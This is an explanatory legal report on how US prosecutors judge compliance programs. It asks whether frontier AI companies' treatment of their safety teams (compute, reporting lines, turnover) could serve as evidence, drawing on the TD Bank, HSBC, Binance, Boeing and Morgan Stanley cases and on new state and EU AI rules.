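# Resources, independence and staff turnover of AI safety teams as evidence for prosecutors

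## How prosecutors judge a compliance function, and where AI safety teams fit

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs safety teams whose main job is to study, test for or limit serious harm from the company's models. Former employees, journalists and people suing the companies have made public a fair amount about these teams, including how much computing power they received, whom they answered to and how many of their members left.

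US prosecutors have long considered facts like these when judging a company's compliance function, the people who run its compliance program. Most large companies have such a program, made up of policies, staff and controls meant to prevent and detect violations of law. When a company comes under criminal investigation, prosecutors ask whether the compliance staff had enough money and independence, and whether management listened to them. If the program exists only in documents, prosecutors call it a "paper program" and give the company little or no credit for it.

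Prosecutors have not yet said publicly whether a company's treatment of its AI safety team could serve as the same kind of evidence. They consider such evidence only once they suspect a crime, and underfunding a safety team is not a federal offence, however many people resign.

### How a company commits a crime

Under federal law, a corporation is criminally liable if an employee or agent of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and means, at least in part, to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this principle, called vicarious liability, in 1909 in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*.

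A company can also be criminally liable when an employee disobeys its instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a hotel company whose purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with a boycott, even though company policy forbade this and the agent's manager had told the agent not to do it. Similarly, a salesperson at an AI company might tell a hospital chain that a model passed safety tests it was never given, in order to close a contract. If that is fraud, the company has probably committed fraud too, even if its code of conduct forbids it.

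Nearly any large company can therefore be convicted for what one employee did, and a good compliance program is no defence at trial. The program does count in the decisions that prosecutors and judges make before and after trial.

Prosecutors first consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge the company. A decision not to charge is called a declination. The Justice Department's manual lists factors they must weigh, including whether the program was adequate and effective. They assess it both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision, so a company that neglected its program and then repaired it can still get some credit.

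If prosecutors do proceed, the compliance program affects the form of the settlement. The company may plead guilty. It may instead sign a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and drop it if the company keeps its promises, or a non-prosecution agreement, under which they file no charge. Prosecutors may also require a monitor, an outsider who supervises the company's reforms at the company's expense. Federal courts calculate the fine from the Sentencing Guidelines, which provide a reduction for an effective program.

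Published statistics cover only companies that were sentenced, and those companies almost never receive the reduction for an effective compliance program. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and eleven of them received it (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*). In fiscal 2025, one of the 36 companies whose fines the courts set by formula qualified, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

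Grilli and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program, and suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecution. The numbers don't really establish that, because about 70% of these organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have programs whether or not they are prosecuted. The figure of eleven is also hard to interpret, since about a quarter of the cases were environmental, and the fine formula that contains the reduction does not apply to environmental crimes. The Commission also collects no data on deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, where one would expect to find the large companies with respectable programs. Any benefit a company gets from a well-funded compliance function probably comes mostly before sentencing.

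### The questions prosecutors ask

The main text on how prosecutors judge a compliance function is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (ECCP), which the Department's Criminal Division last revised in September 2024. Its three central questions are whether the program is well designed, whether it is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", and whether it works in practice. The Department lists sample questions under each but warns that they are neither a checklist nor a formula. Prosecutors adjust them to the company's size, industry and risks.

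Most of what the public knows about AI safety teams falls under the middle question, in a part headed "Autonomy and Resources".

To judge seniority, prosecutors compare the compliance function with the company's other strategic functions on pay, title, reporting line (the chain of people a team answers to, up to the chief executive or the board) and access to decision-makers. They also ask whether the head of compliance holds another job. For an AI company, the natural comparison is between the head of safety and the heads of research and product.

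Prosecutors ask whether the company paid for enough staff to audit, document and analyze, and to act on the results. In 2024 the Department added a question about whether there is an imbalance between the technology a company uses to capture market opportunities and the technology it uses to detect and reduce risk. The Department had data analytics in mind. At a frontier AI company the scarce resource is compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models, and the same question applies to it almost unchanged.

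Prosecutors also ask whether the company ever denied compliance staff's requests for resources, "and if so, on what grounds". The grounds matter because most teams ask for more than they get. A manager who turned down a request because two other groups had a better claim on the same chips is in a different position from one who turned it down because the results might delay a launch. The evidence of the manager's reason will usually be in emails that prosecutors can get only by subpoena.

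Prosecutors also want to know whether compliance staff could get the records they needed in reasonable time, and what the company did about any obstacles. Similarly, a safety team that must test a model needs access to it early enough for the results to matter.

Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff report directly to any director or to the audit committee, how often they meet with directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. Directors are less likely to hear about a problem with the chief executive if the chief executive is in the room.

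The Department asks only one question about turnover, which is what the rate has been for "compliance and relevant control function personnel". It gives no threshold or benchmark and doesn't say what prosecutors should infer from the answer. A rate of 30% a year might mean that staff had given up on being heard, or that a competitor offered them three times the salary. To interpret such a rate, prosecutors would need the rate for the rest of the company, the rate at its rivals and the reasons people gave for leaving.

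Under the ECCP, prosecutors ask how a company responded to "specific instances where compliance raised concerns", and whether it stopped, changed or looked harder at any deal as a result. No ECCP question explicitly covers who was overruled, but this one comes closest. Prosecutors also ask whether managers impeded compliance staff in their duties. A company that can point to a launch it delayed over such concerns has a concrete answer. One that can't may still have an innocent explanation, perhaps that the concerns were minor or wrong, but it will have to explain each case. A team's written warning to an executive is also evidence that the executive knew of the concern, and knowledge is an element of many crimes.

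Prosecutors also ask who sets the pay and bonuses of the people who investigate misconduct, and whether that arrangement leaves them free to investigate. This question gets little attention, but it bears on AI companies. A safety researcher paid largely in company stock may lose money if their finding delays a product.

The U.S. Department of Justice tells its prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a compliance program failed, and that a program was probably working if it caught the misconduct in time for the company to fix and report it.

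### Whether the 2024 text still stands

The September 2024 version of the guidance still applies, as far as lawyers who advise companies can tell. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* (2026) says it continues to guide assessments, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, treated it as current in July 2026.

The doubt arises because on March 10, 2026, the Justice Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal matters except antitrust cases. The policy replaces "all component-specific or U.S. Attorney's Office-specific corporate enforcement policies", as quoted in Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The ECCP comes from one component, the Criminal Division, but it is a guide to judging compliance programs. Unlike the replaced policies, it doesn't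 set the terms on which companies get leniency, and commentators writing after March still use it.

Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, compared the new policy with the Criminal Division's version of May 2025 and found that the core had not changed. The Department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reported its own misconduct, fully cooperated, and "timely and appropriately remediated", provided there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that fails to meet these conditions only because its good-faith report did not technically qualify, or because of aggravating factors, will normally receive a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years with no monitor. Prosecutors have discretion over how to resolve all other cases.

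The near-miss company used to get a fixed 75% off the bottom of the guideline fine range and now gets between 50% and 75%, so the quality of its cooperation and repairs affects the fine. A similar earlier crime can now count against a company no matter how long ago it happened. A company that learns of misconduct from an internal whistleblower must now report it as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days, whereas before it could take the full 120 days. Prosecutors must also explain in each settlement why the company received the credit it did, which over time should show outsiders how much weight prosecutors give to staffing and independence.

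The new policy did not change the standards for remediation, which a company must meet to receive a declination. The company must find the root cause of the misconduct and put an effective, risk-based compliance program in place. In judging that program, prosecutors still look at the resources the company gave it and the authority and independence of its staff.

According to Paul, Weiss, a report made only to a regulator or a state government generally does not count as voluntary self-disclosure. An AI company that files a safety incident report with a California agency may get some credit for cooperation or remediation, but the filing will not usually make a declination available unless the company also tells the Justice Department.

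### What the credit is worth in dollars

Chapter Eight of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) contains the rules for sentencing organizations. Since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, judges may depart from the Guidelines but must still start from them.

Section 8B2.1 defines an effective program. Directors must understand and oversee it, and a named senior person must have overall responsibility for it. The company must give the people who run it day to day "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access to the governing authority" (normally the board) or to a suitable committee of it.

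Under section 8C2.5, the court calculates a culpability score based on the company's conduct. Every company starts with five points. The court adds five more if the company has 5,000 or more employees and a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Under subsection (f), the court subtracts three points for an effective compliance program.

When senior managers were involved, though, the company loses those three points unless it meets four conditions. The people who run the program must have direct reporting obligations to the board or a committee of it. The program must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to. The company must have reported the offence promptly to the authorities. Finally, nobody who ran the program can have taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. The Commission defines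 a direct reporting obligation as express authority to speak personally to the board, promptly on any matter involving possible crime and at least once a year on how the program is doing.

The base fine is the largest of a figure from a table, the company's gain from the offence, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If a company has over 5,000 employees and a senior executive took part in the offence, five points are added to the starting score of five. At a score of ten, the court multiplies the base fine by 2 and by 4 to set the range, so a base fine of $100 million would give a range of $200 million to $400 million. Three points of compliance credit would lower the score to seven, where the multipliers are 1.4 and 2.8 and the range is $140 million to $280 million.

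| Credits earned | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $200–400 million |
| Effective program only (−3) | 7 | $140–280 million |
| Self-report, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility only (−5) | 5 | $100–200 million |
| Both (−8) | 2 | $40–80 million |

The row with a score of seven is somewhat artificial. A company can keep the program credit despite an executive's involvement only if it caught the offence itself and reported it promptly, and a company that did so will usually earn most or all of the separate reduction for reporting and cooperating. So a company with an executive involved will realistically fall in either the top row or the bottom one, and having a compliance officer with a reporting line to the board is one of the factors that determine which.

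Congress also caps the fine for a felony at the greatest of $500,000, twice the gain or twice the loss. If the $100 million is the gain or loss on a single count, the fine cannot exceed $200 million. The company without credit then faces exactly $200 million, and the company with three points of credit faces between $140 million and $200 million.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the figures in the base fine table for offences committed on or after November 1, 2026. The base fine at level 37 rises from $100 million to $150 million, so the same company with a score of ten would face $300–600 million. Earlier offences stay on the old table, and the multipliers above still apply.

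Company size has a fairly small effect on the fine range. A company with 1,000 to 4,999 employees gets four points instead of the five given to a larger one, for a total score of nine and a range of $180–360 million. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, each have far more than 5,000 employees. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the number of points would depend on which legal entity prosecutors charged and how many people it employed.

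The formula covers only listed offences, which include fraud and computer trespass but not crimes against the person. If a prosecutor charged an AI company over a death, the judge would therefore set the fine under the general sentencing statutes, and the three-point credit would not apply.

### Do safety teams belong in this picture?

"Safety" at an AI company covers several jobs. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make models behave as their developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Evaluation staff test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or break into computers. Monitoring staff watch for misuse of the products and close the accounts of customers responsible for it. A smaller group administers the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and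 for responding when a test reveals a danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known, and Meta and xAI publish their own. Policy staff write rules and deal with governments.

Evaluation staff are much like compliance staff when the company's rules require them to test a model before release. The ECCP calls people with approval authority in a control process "gatekeepers", and prosecutors ask whether they know what to look for and how to escalate a concern. Monitoring resembles a bank's screening of transactions for money laundering, which TD Bank underfunded, leading to guilty pleas in 2024. Administering a safety framework is close to ordinary compliance work. Alignment and interpretability research have no counterpart in a compliance department, and their counterpart in older industries,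 if they have one, is the laboratory.

The companies can argue that prosecutors' questions about the compliance function should not extend to safety teams. The Sentencing Commission defines a compliance and ethics program as "a program designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct", and safety teams mostly worry about harms that no criminal statute mentions, some of which have never happened. The companies also have lawyers and compliance officers who can answer those questions.

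Research groups also behave differently from compliance departments. Managers start and cancel research projects all the time, so an outsider can learn little from a refused request for compute. Researchers are in very high demand and often leave for reasons unrelated to conscience. A bank examiner has some idea how many analysts it takes to clear a given number of alerts, but nobody knows how large an alignment team should be. Prosecutors could also do harm by misreading this evidence. If they treat every memo from a worried researcher as a potential exhibit, a company has reason to employ fewer worried researchers or to discourage them from writing memos.

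These arguments are good for research but weaker for the rest of a safety team's work. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider whether a program could detect "the particular types of misconduct most likely to occur" in the company's line of business. For a company that sells AI models and makes public promises about testing them, false statements about that testing are an obvious candidate, and the people who ran the tests are best placed to notice them. The department's Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs (ECCP) also covers more than the compliance department, since its questions on turnover, refused requests and board access include "control" functions or personnel. A prosecutor can therefore ask how many of a safety team's evaluators quit without first deciding that the team is the compliance function.

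In a speech published on CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, a Justice Department official said the 2024 revision was meant partly to make prosecutors look at how companies manage the risks of AI. The revision was aimed mainly at businesses that use AI, such as a bank with an automated lending tool. But prosecutors now ask how a company limits "deliberate or reckless misuse" of its technology, and whether it tests that the technology works as intended. If they put those questions to OpenAI or Anthropic, someone from a safety team would have to answer them.

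The relevance of a safety team's resources therefore depends largely on the crime. If an employee bribes a foreign official to get a permit for a data center, the team's budget is irrelevant. If the company told a government buyer that it had completed tests which its evaluators had no time to run, the budget is important evidence. Harder cases fall between these two, such as a customer using a model to commit a crime that a larger monitoring team might have caught. A prosecutor would first have to show that the company itself broke some law, and the monitoring team's staffing doesn't prove that.

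Ten departures from an interpretability group are therefore different evidence from ten departures from the team that signs off on releases. Accounts of a "safety exodus" rarely separate the two.

### Prosecutors outside Washington

The ECCP guides Justice Department lawyers, and the Sentencing Guidelines govern federal courts. Neither binds state attorneys general or local district attorneys, who enforce state criminal law under their own policies. Florida's investigation of OpenAI is a state matter. State prosecutors may use the ECCP's questions, which are public and convenient, but a company has no right to the federal penalty reductions in a state case.

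State law on corporate guilt also differs from federal law. Many states follow some version of the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state legislatures, under which a company is liable for serious crimes only through the conduct of its leaders. In New York, for instance, the board or a "high managerial agent" must generally have engaged in, authorized or recklessly tolerated the crime. This is harder for prosecutors to prove than what the federal rule requires. It also makes it more important whether executives overruled internal experts, because a record of warnings that executives read and set aside is very strong evidence of reckless tolerance. The Code also gives companies a defence to some offences if the responsible manager used due diligence to prevent them, whereas under federal law diligence only reduces the penalty.

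### What AI-specific rules require

Rules written for AI companies matter even to federal prosecutors because of a note in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual*. Under the note, a company's failure to follow the usual practice of its industry, or the standards government rules set for it, counts against it when a court decides whether its compliance program was effective. As legislatures set more requirements for how AI companies govern themselves, there are more standards a company can fail to meet.

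So far the American rules say little about resources. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The legislature set no minimum budget or headcount and prescribed no reporting line to the board. What it did do is forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. (The law also protects whistleblowers.)

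Once the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the people who run the framework's tests are helping it obey the law, whatever their job titles. This weakens the argument that safety work has nothing to do with compliance. Their work still doesn't fully fit the federal definition, which concerns crimes.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to resemble California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.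 An auditor's report would be a far better source on whether a safety team could do its job than former members' recollections.

The most specific text is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including oversight by the board or a board committee and some form of internal assurance, such as an audit function. Their management bodies must ensure that the people with those responsibilities get suitable staff, money, access to information, and compute. Signatories also agree to give staff who assess risk enough independence to do so without bias.

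The code's list is close to the ECCP's, but it adds compute and explicitly covers safety staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, so a prosecutor could not treat the code's staffing commitments as promises Meta had made, and would have to argue that its competitors' signatures had made them industry practice.

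## Criminal cases that turned on underfunded or overruled compliance staff

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to money-laundering crimes on October 10, 2024. Prosecutors built much of the case on how the bank had funded and staffed compliance. Few public records show as fully how prosecutors use such facts.

### TD Bank and the flat budget

The Bank Secrecy Act requires every US bank to run a program against money laundering, with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, an independent audit and checks on customers. A bank that willfully fails to keep an adequate program commits a crime. TD's US bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate without an adequate program, file inaccurate reports of large cash transactions, and launder money. Its parent company pleaded guilty to the program and reporting offences.

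The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which both companies admitted was true, sets out the history. Senior executives expected every department, including anti-money-laundering, to keep its budget flat from year to year, a rule they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US controls in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. In 2019 the head of the anti-money-laundering department wrote to the executive responsible for its budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed essentially flat.

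The bank's main control was software that compared payments with rules and sent alerts to analysts. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no rules and removed at least nine. The software checked about 8% of transactions by number. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored, though prosecutors acknowledged that some of these were low-risk.

In 2012 the bank's staff proposed rules for monitoring electronic transfers between US bank accounts, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee's attempts in 2019 and 2020 also failed. In 2015 a regulator told the bank to watch its high-risk customers more closely, and staff began designing rules for this the next year. Executives suspended the project for lack of resources, briefly revived it, and suspended it again in 2017, partly because of "cost". The bank told the regulator in three successive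 annual examinations that the rules were in development, but it never put them into use.

For much of the period, one employee handled the thousands of requests a year to close customers' accounts, although staff had asked for more people. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts before it closed them.

Prosecutors had a good answer to the argument, open to any company, that a bigger budget would have made no difference. In about 2011 the bank switched off its rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. While the rules were off, one laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single account without setting off an alert. Prosecutors calculated that one of the old rules would have produced about 161 alerts on that account and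 another 271 on the business accounts of a second network.

The second network belonged to Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through the bank and gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Branch staff reported some of this activity. But the team that received their reports was understaffed and had a backlog, so in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches to stop reporting certain repeat customers, including Sze's network. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

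At an AI company, the equivalent would be staff proposing a test or filter that would have caught the particular harm under investigation, and management rejecting it because of cost. That is much harder to show than a general shortage of money.

### Who knew, and who refused

Prosecutors had to prove that TD Bank acted willfully, so they recorded who had warned it and when. Regulators had fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013, and the head of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau said at the time that a "poorly resourced and trained staff" was unacceptable in such a critical function. The regulator, the bank's own auditors and three sets of consultants found further weaknesses in later years.

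In 2018, another US bank settled a criminal case, partly over its decision to stop testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. TD's senior US anti-money-laundering executive then told an internal committee that TD studied such cases and did a lot of this testing itself. In fact, TD had effectively stopped because of competing priorities and limited resources, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 rules. TD's executives had read about the other bank's mistake, which matters because prosecutors now ask whether a company learned from misconduct at similar companies (Brower, *Is Your Compliance Program Up to Date?*).

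Prosecutors also quoted an internal chat in which a technologist in the department asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank's controls and a manager replied "Easy target".

The head of the department blamed old technology for the missing rules. Prosecutors answered that the bank had not set up effective manual checks in the meantime, which would have needed staff rather than new software.

At TD Bank, the compliance department's two top executives enforced the flat budget themselves and turned down their own subordinates. Both boasted in their self-assessments that they could work within that budget. The more junior of the two also needed the other's approval for the US budget and for every hire. If a head of safety at an AI company testifies that the team had all it needed, a prosecutor will want to hear from the people one or two levels below.

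The business side did get its way on other matters. In 2019 analysts reported that customers were moving money to Colombia through cash machines and recommended changes, including an investigation of possible insiders. Over the next eighteen months the bank adopted none of them, and managers abandoned proposed changes to branch policy because they would affect the "customer experience" and require extra staff. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021, and five branch employees were taking bribes to help move the money.

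### What it cost TD Bank

The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024) cites the flat budget, the bank's preference for growth over compliance, and senior executives' understanding of the budget rule's effect as signs of how pervasive the offence was. Prosecutors gave the bank no credit for self-reporting because it had not reported itself. They took 20% off the fine for cooperation, which they called limited in some respects, partly because the bank had failed to point out the well-known gap in its monitoring.

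TD Bank's parent company agreed to a fine of about $1.43 billion. The bank agreed to a $500,000 fine and to forfeit $452 million, so the criminal total was about $1.89 billion. Regulators' penalties brought the total to $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*. TD also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. The U.S. District Court (2024) in Newark accepted the bank's plea that November. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) quotes the bank as having "taken full responsibility for the failures".

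In 2025 the Justice Department released several companies from their monitors early. PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement* names Glencore, NatWest and Austal USA, and quotes the head of the Criminal Division saying monitors can "interfere with lawful business operations". iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight* reported in September 2025 that the department had kept TD Bank's monitor in place.

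### HSBC and Binance

Prosecutors had used the same law in 2012 against HSBC, where the staffing was worse. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC also admitted, lists four failures that let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through HSBC's US bank, including a failure to provide adequate staff and other resources.

In 2007 senior business executives at HSBC told the anti-money-laundering department to freeze its staffing, as part of a drive to raise the bank's return on equity. Managers did this partly by not replacing people who left. When the US head of the department left, the head of compliance took over the work on top of her own. When the top compliance officer for North America left, the general counsel took on that job too, over the objections of the global head of compliance. By March 2008 four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts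 on suspicious wire transfers a month, or more than 150 per person per working day. After the investigation began, HSBC increased the number of reviewers to about 430.

Several HSBC employees said that managers discouraged requests for more staff and that they eventually stopped asking. This makes answers to the ECCP's question about refused requests harder to interpret, because a company with no refusals on file may have granted the requests it received, or its staff may have stopped making them.

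Senior business executives at HSBC's Mexican affiliate repeatedly overruled a committee that could recommend closing suspicious accounts. In 2007 a compliance officer at the parent company urged the committee to stand firm, warning, "We have seen this movie before, and it ends badly." At the end of 2008 about 675 accounts were awaiting closure on suspicion of money laundering, and all stayed open into 2009.

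HSBC avoided a conviction by signing a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department. Under the agreement, which also covered breaches of US sanctions, the bank forfeited $1.256 billion and accepted a monitor. It paid another $665 million in civil penalties, according to the DEA. Prosecutors gave weight to improvements the bank had already made. HSBC's US bank had spent about nine times as much on its money-laundering controls in 2011 as in 2009, and had increased the full-time staff from 92 to about 880. It had also separated compliance from the legal department and had its head of anti-money-laundering report regularly to the board. The agreement expired in December 2017 and prosecutors dropped the charges.

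Compliance failures at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, came more from a founder who did not want the controls than from a shortage of staff. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay over $4 billion. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and resigned, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Zhao had written in 2019 that if the company had blocked American customers from the start, "Binance will not be as big as we are today", according to InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty*.

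Binance's compliance staff knew that the company's controls were inadequate. *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* quotes a compliance employee who joked in 2019 that the company needed a banner reading "is washing drug money too hard these days - come to binance". The law generally attributes to a corporation what its employees know in the course of their work, so when staff see a problem they cannot fix, their awareness does little to protect the company and can become evidence against it.

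President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported on internal records suggesting that more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran. Binance denied firing investigators for raising concerns about this, and its chief executive said the company had found no sanctions violations, according to Unchained's *Treasury Privately Demands Binance Comply With 2023 Monitoring Program*. By September 2026 US prosecutors were investigating Binance again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*.

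It isn't clear how much the Justice Department's monitor at Binance is still doing. CryptoRank reported that only the Treasury's monitor was still active. But in April, Senator Blumenthal (2026) was still asking the department, in *Letter from Sen Blumenthal to Acting AG Todd Blanche*, whether Binance had obstructed the department's monitor and whether anyone had discussed ending the monitorship early.

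### Underfunding as an offence and as evidence

TD Bank, HSBC and Binance all had a legal duty to run an adequate compliance program, so running an underfunded one could itself be a crime. The Justice Department (2024) alleged that TD Bank's failure to "appropriately fund" its program helped make the program willfully deficient. To convict on that charge, prosecutors must prove that the defendant is a financial institution, that its program was inadequate and that it acted willfully. The bank's flat budget was evidence that the program was inadequate, and the emails about the budget were evidence of willfulness.

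AI companies have no such federal duty, so prosecutors would first need a different offence, perhaps a false statement to a federal agency. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had held its safety researchers to the same amount of compute for five years while its revenue grew tenfold, that could then help prosecutors show what executives knew, or that the problem went well beyond one salesperson.

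None of the five companies has publicly settled a US criminal case over its safety work. The nearest precedent is probably in aviation, where prosecutors charged a manufacturer with deceiving the government about its product's safety.

### Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA therefore left the software out of its report on how airlines should train their pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

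There was evidence that Boeing's engineers lacked independence. In 2020 a House committee reported that 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had perceived undue pressure. Prosecutors based the charge on the deception, not on this evidence, and wrote that the deception was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

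The pilots who deceived the regulator were technical experts whose job included telling it how the aircraft behaved, much as an AI company's safety evaluators might tell a government agency how a model behaves. A prosecutor therefore can't assume that the safety experts raised the alarm.

Boeing's compliance program became central to the case only in 2024. That January, days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. Unlike TD Bank, Boeing had not committed a crime by having an inadequate program, but it had promised an adequate one in return for leniency, and breaking that promise exposed it to prosecution on the original charge.

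Boeing and the Justice Department agreed in July 2024 on a guilty plea with an outside monitor. A federal judge in Texas rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the department would choose the monitor. In May 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement, in which Boeing agreed to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality programs and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 but made clear that he disagreed with the outcome, and relatives of the victims took the matter to an appeals court.

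In the 2025 agreement, for example, prosecutors put a figure on compliance resources, but they set it as a condition of leniency. A spending requirement also doesn't guarantee that managers will listen to the people they hire with the money.

### Morgan Stanley, which prosecutors did not charge

Garth Peterson ran Morgan Stanley's real-estate office in Shanghai. In 2006 he arranged for the bank to sell part of a Shanghai tower at a two-year-old price to a company he secretly owned with a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer. He told colleagues the buyer was a Chinese state company. In 2012 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the accounting controls that US law requires of listed companies, and a court sentenced him to nine months in prison.

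The Justice Department declined to charge Morgan Stanley. The department's *Information*, the document charging Peterson, describes the bank's compliance program at length. Morgan Stanley had more than 500 compliance officers, roughly one for every 120 employees, and they had direct lines to the board. The bank had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law at least seven times, sent him at least 35 reminders, and specifically taught him that employees of Chinese state companies could count as government officials.

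In its press release *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty for Role in Evading Internal*, the Justice Department gave the bank's controls as a reason for not charging it. Prosecutors also noted that the bank had reported the matter itself and cooperated throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the controls influenced the decision. Even with a weak compliance program, the bank might have had a fair defence, because it is doubtful that Peterson meant to benefit it. He wanted to reward an official who had helped Morgan Stanley, but he did so at the bank's expense and partly for his own profit.

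Lawyers disagreed at the time about how important the decision was. JD Supra's *Did I Drink the Koolaid or Read the Plea* (2012) called it the most significant foreign-bribery enforcement matter of the year so far, in reply to another commentator's post titled "Stop Drinking The Kool-Aid". The program did not prevent later misconduct at Morgan Stanley, which signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department's Manhattan office in 2024 after employees leaked clients' plans to sell large blocks of shares.

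### What prosecutors wrote down and what they left out

Prosecutors linked most of what they recorded about compliance staff at TD Bank and HSBC to a date and a manager. They could name the year of a proposal and the level of the executive who rejected it, or the audit finding that was still open a year later. They compared the compliance budget with the company's profits, since a flat budget means little at a company that isn't growing. Where they could, they traced a refused request to the transactions that granting it would have caught.

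Prosecutors hardly mentioned resignations. The TD Bank statement of facts uses none as evidence against the bank. In the HSBC case, prosecutors described senior people leaving but gave no reasons for the departures, and they faulted the bank for leaving the posts empty to save money. Some departures counted in a company's favour, as when prosecutors credited TD Bank with removing or disciplining anti-money-laundering executives involved in the misconduct.

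It may be that nobody at these banks resigned in protest. I suspect the larger reason is that prosecutors had better evidence.

An email in which an executive refuses a request is better evidence of what the executive knew than a resignation, which shows what one employee thought of the company. Current and former compliance staff are still valuable witnesses. TD Bank employees, for example, told prosecutors that budget limits had caused the gaps in monitoring. If ten people left an AI safety team, prosecutors would probably use the departures mainly to identify people to interview about particular requests and warnings.

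These documents are also biased, because prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate them and each side has reasons to include some facts and leave out others. HSBC promised not to contradict its statement of facts in any later prosecution. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), Binance admitted only what it had already admitted in its plea. No court tested the evidence against any of the three at trial.

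Prosecutors also wrote with hindsight, about companies where they had already found a crime. Many other banks must have held compliance budgets flat or turned down requests for staff in the same years, and most of them never appeared in a criminal case. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can tell from these settlements how much underfunding compliance raises the chance of a crime.

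## Statistical studies of risk and compliance functions in other industries

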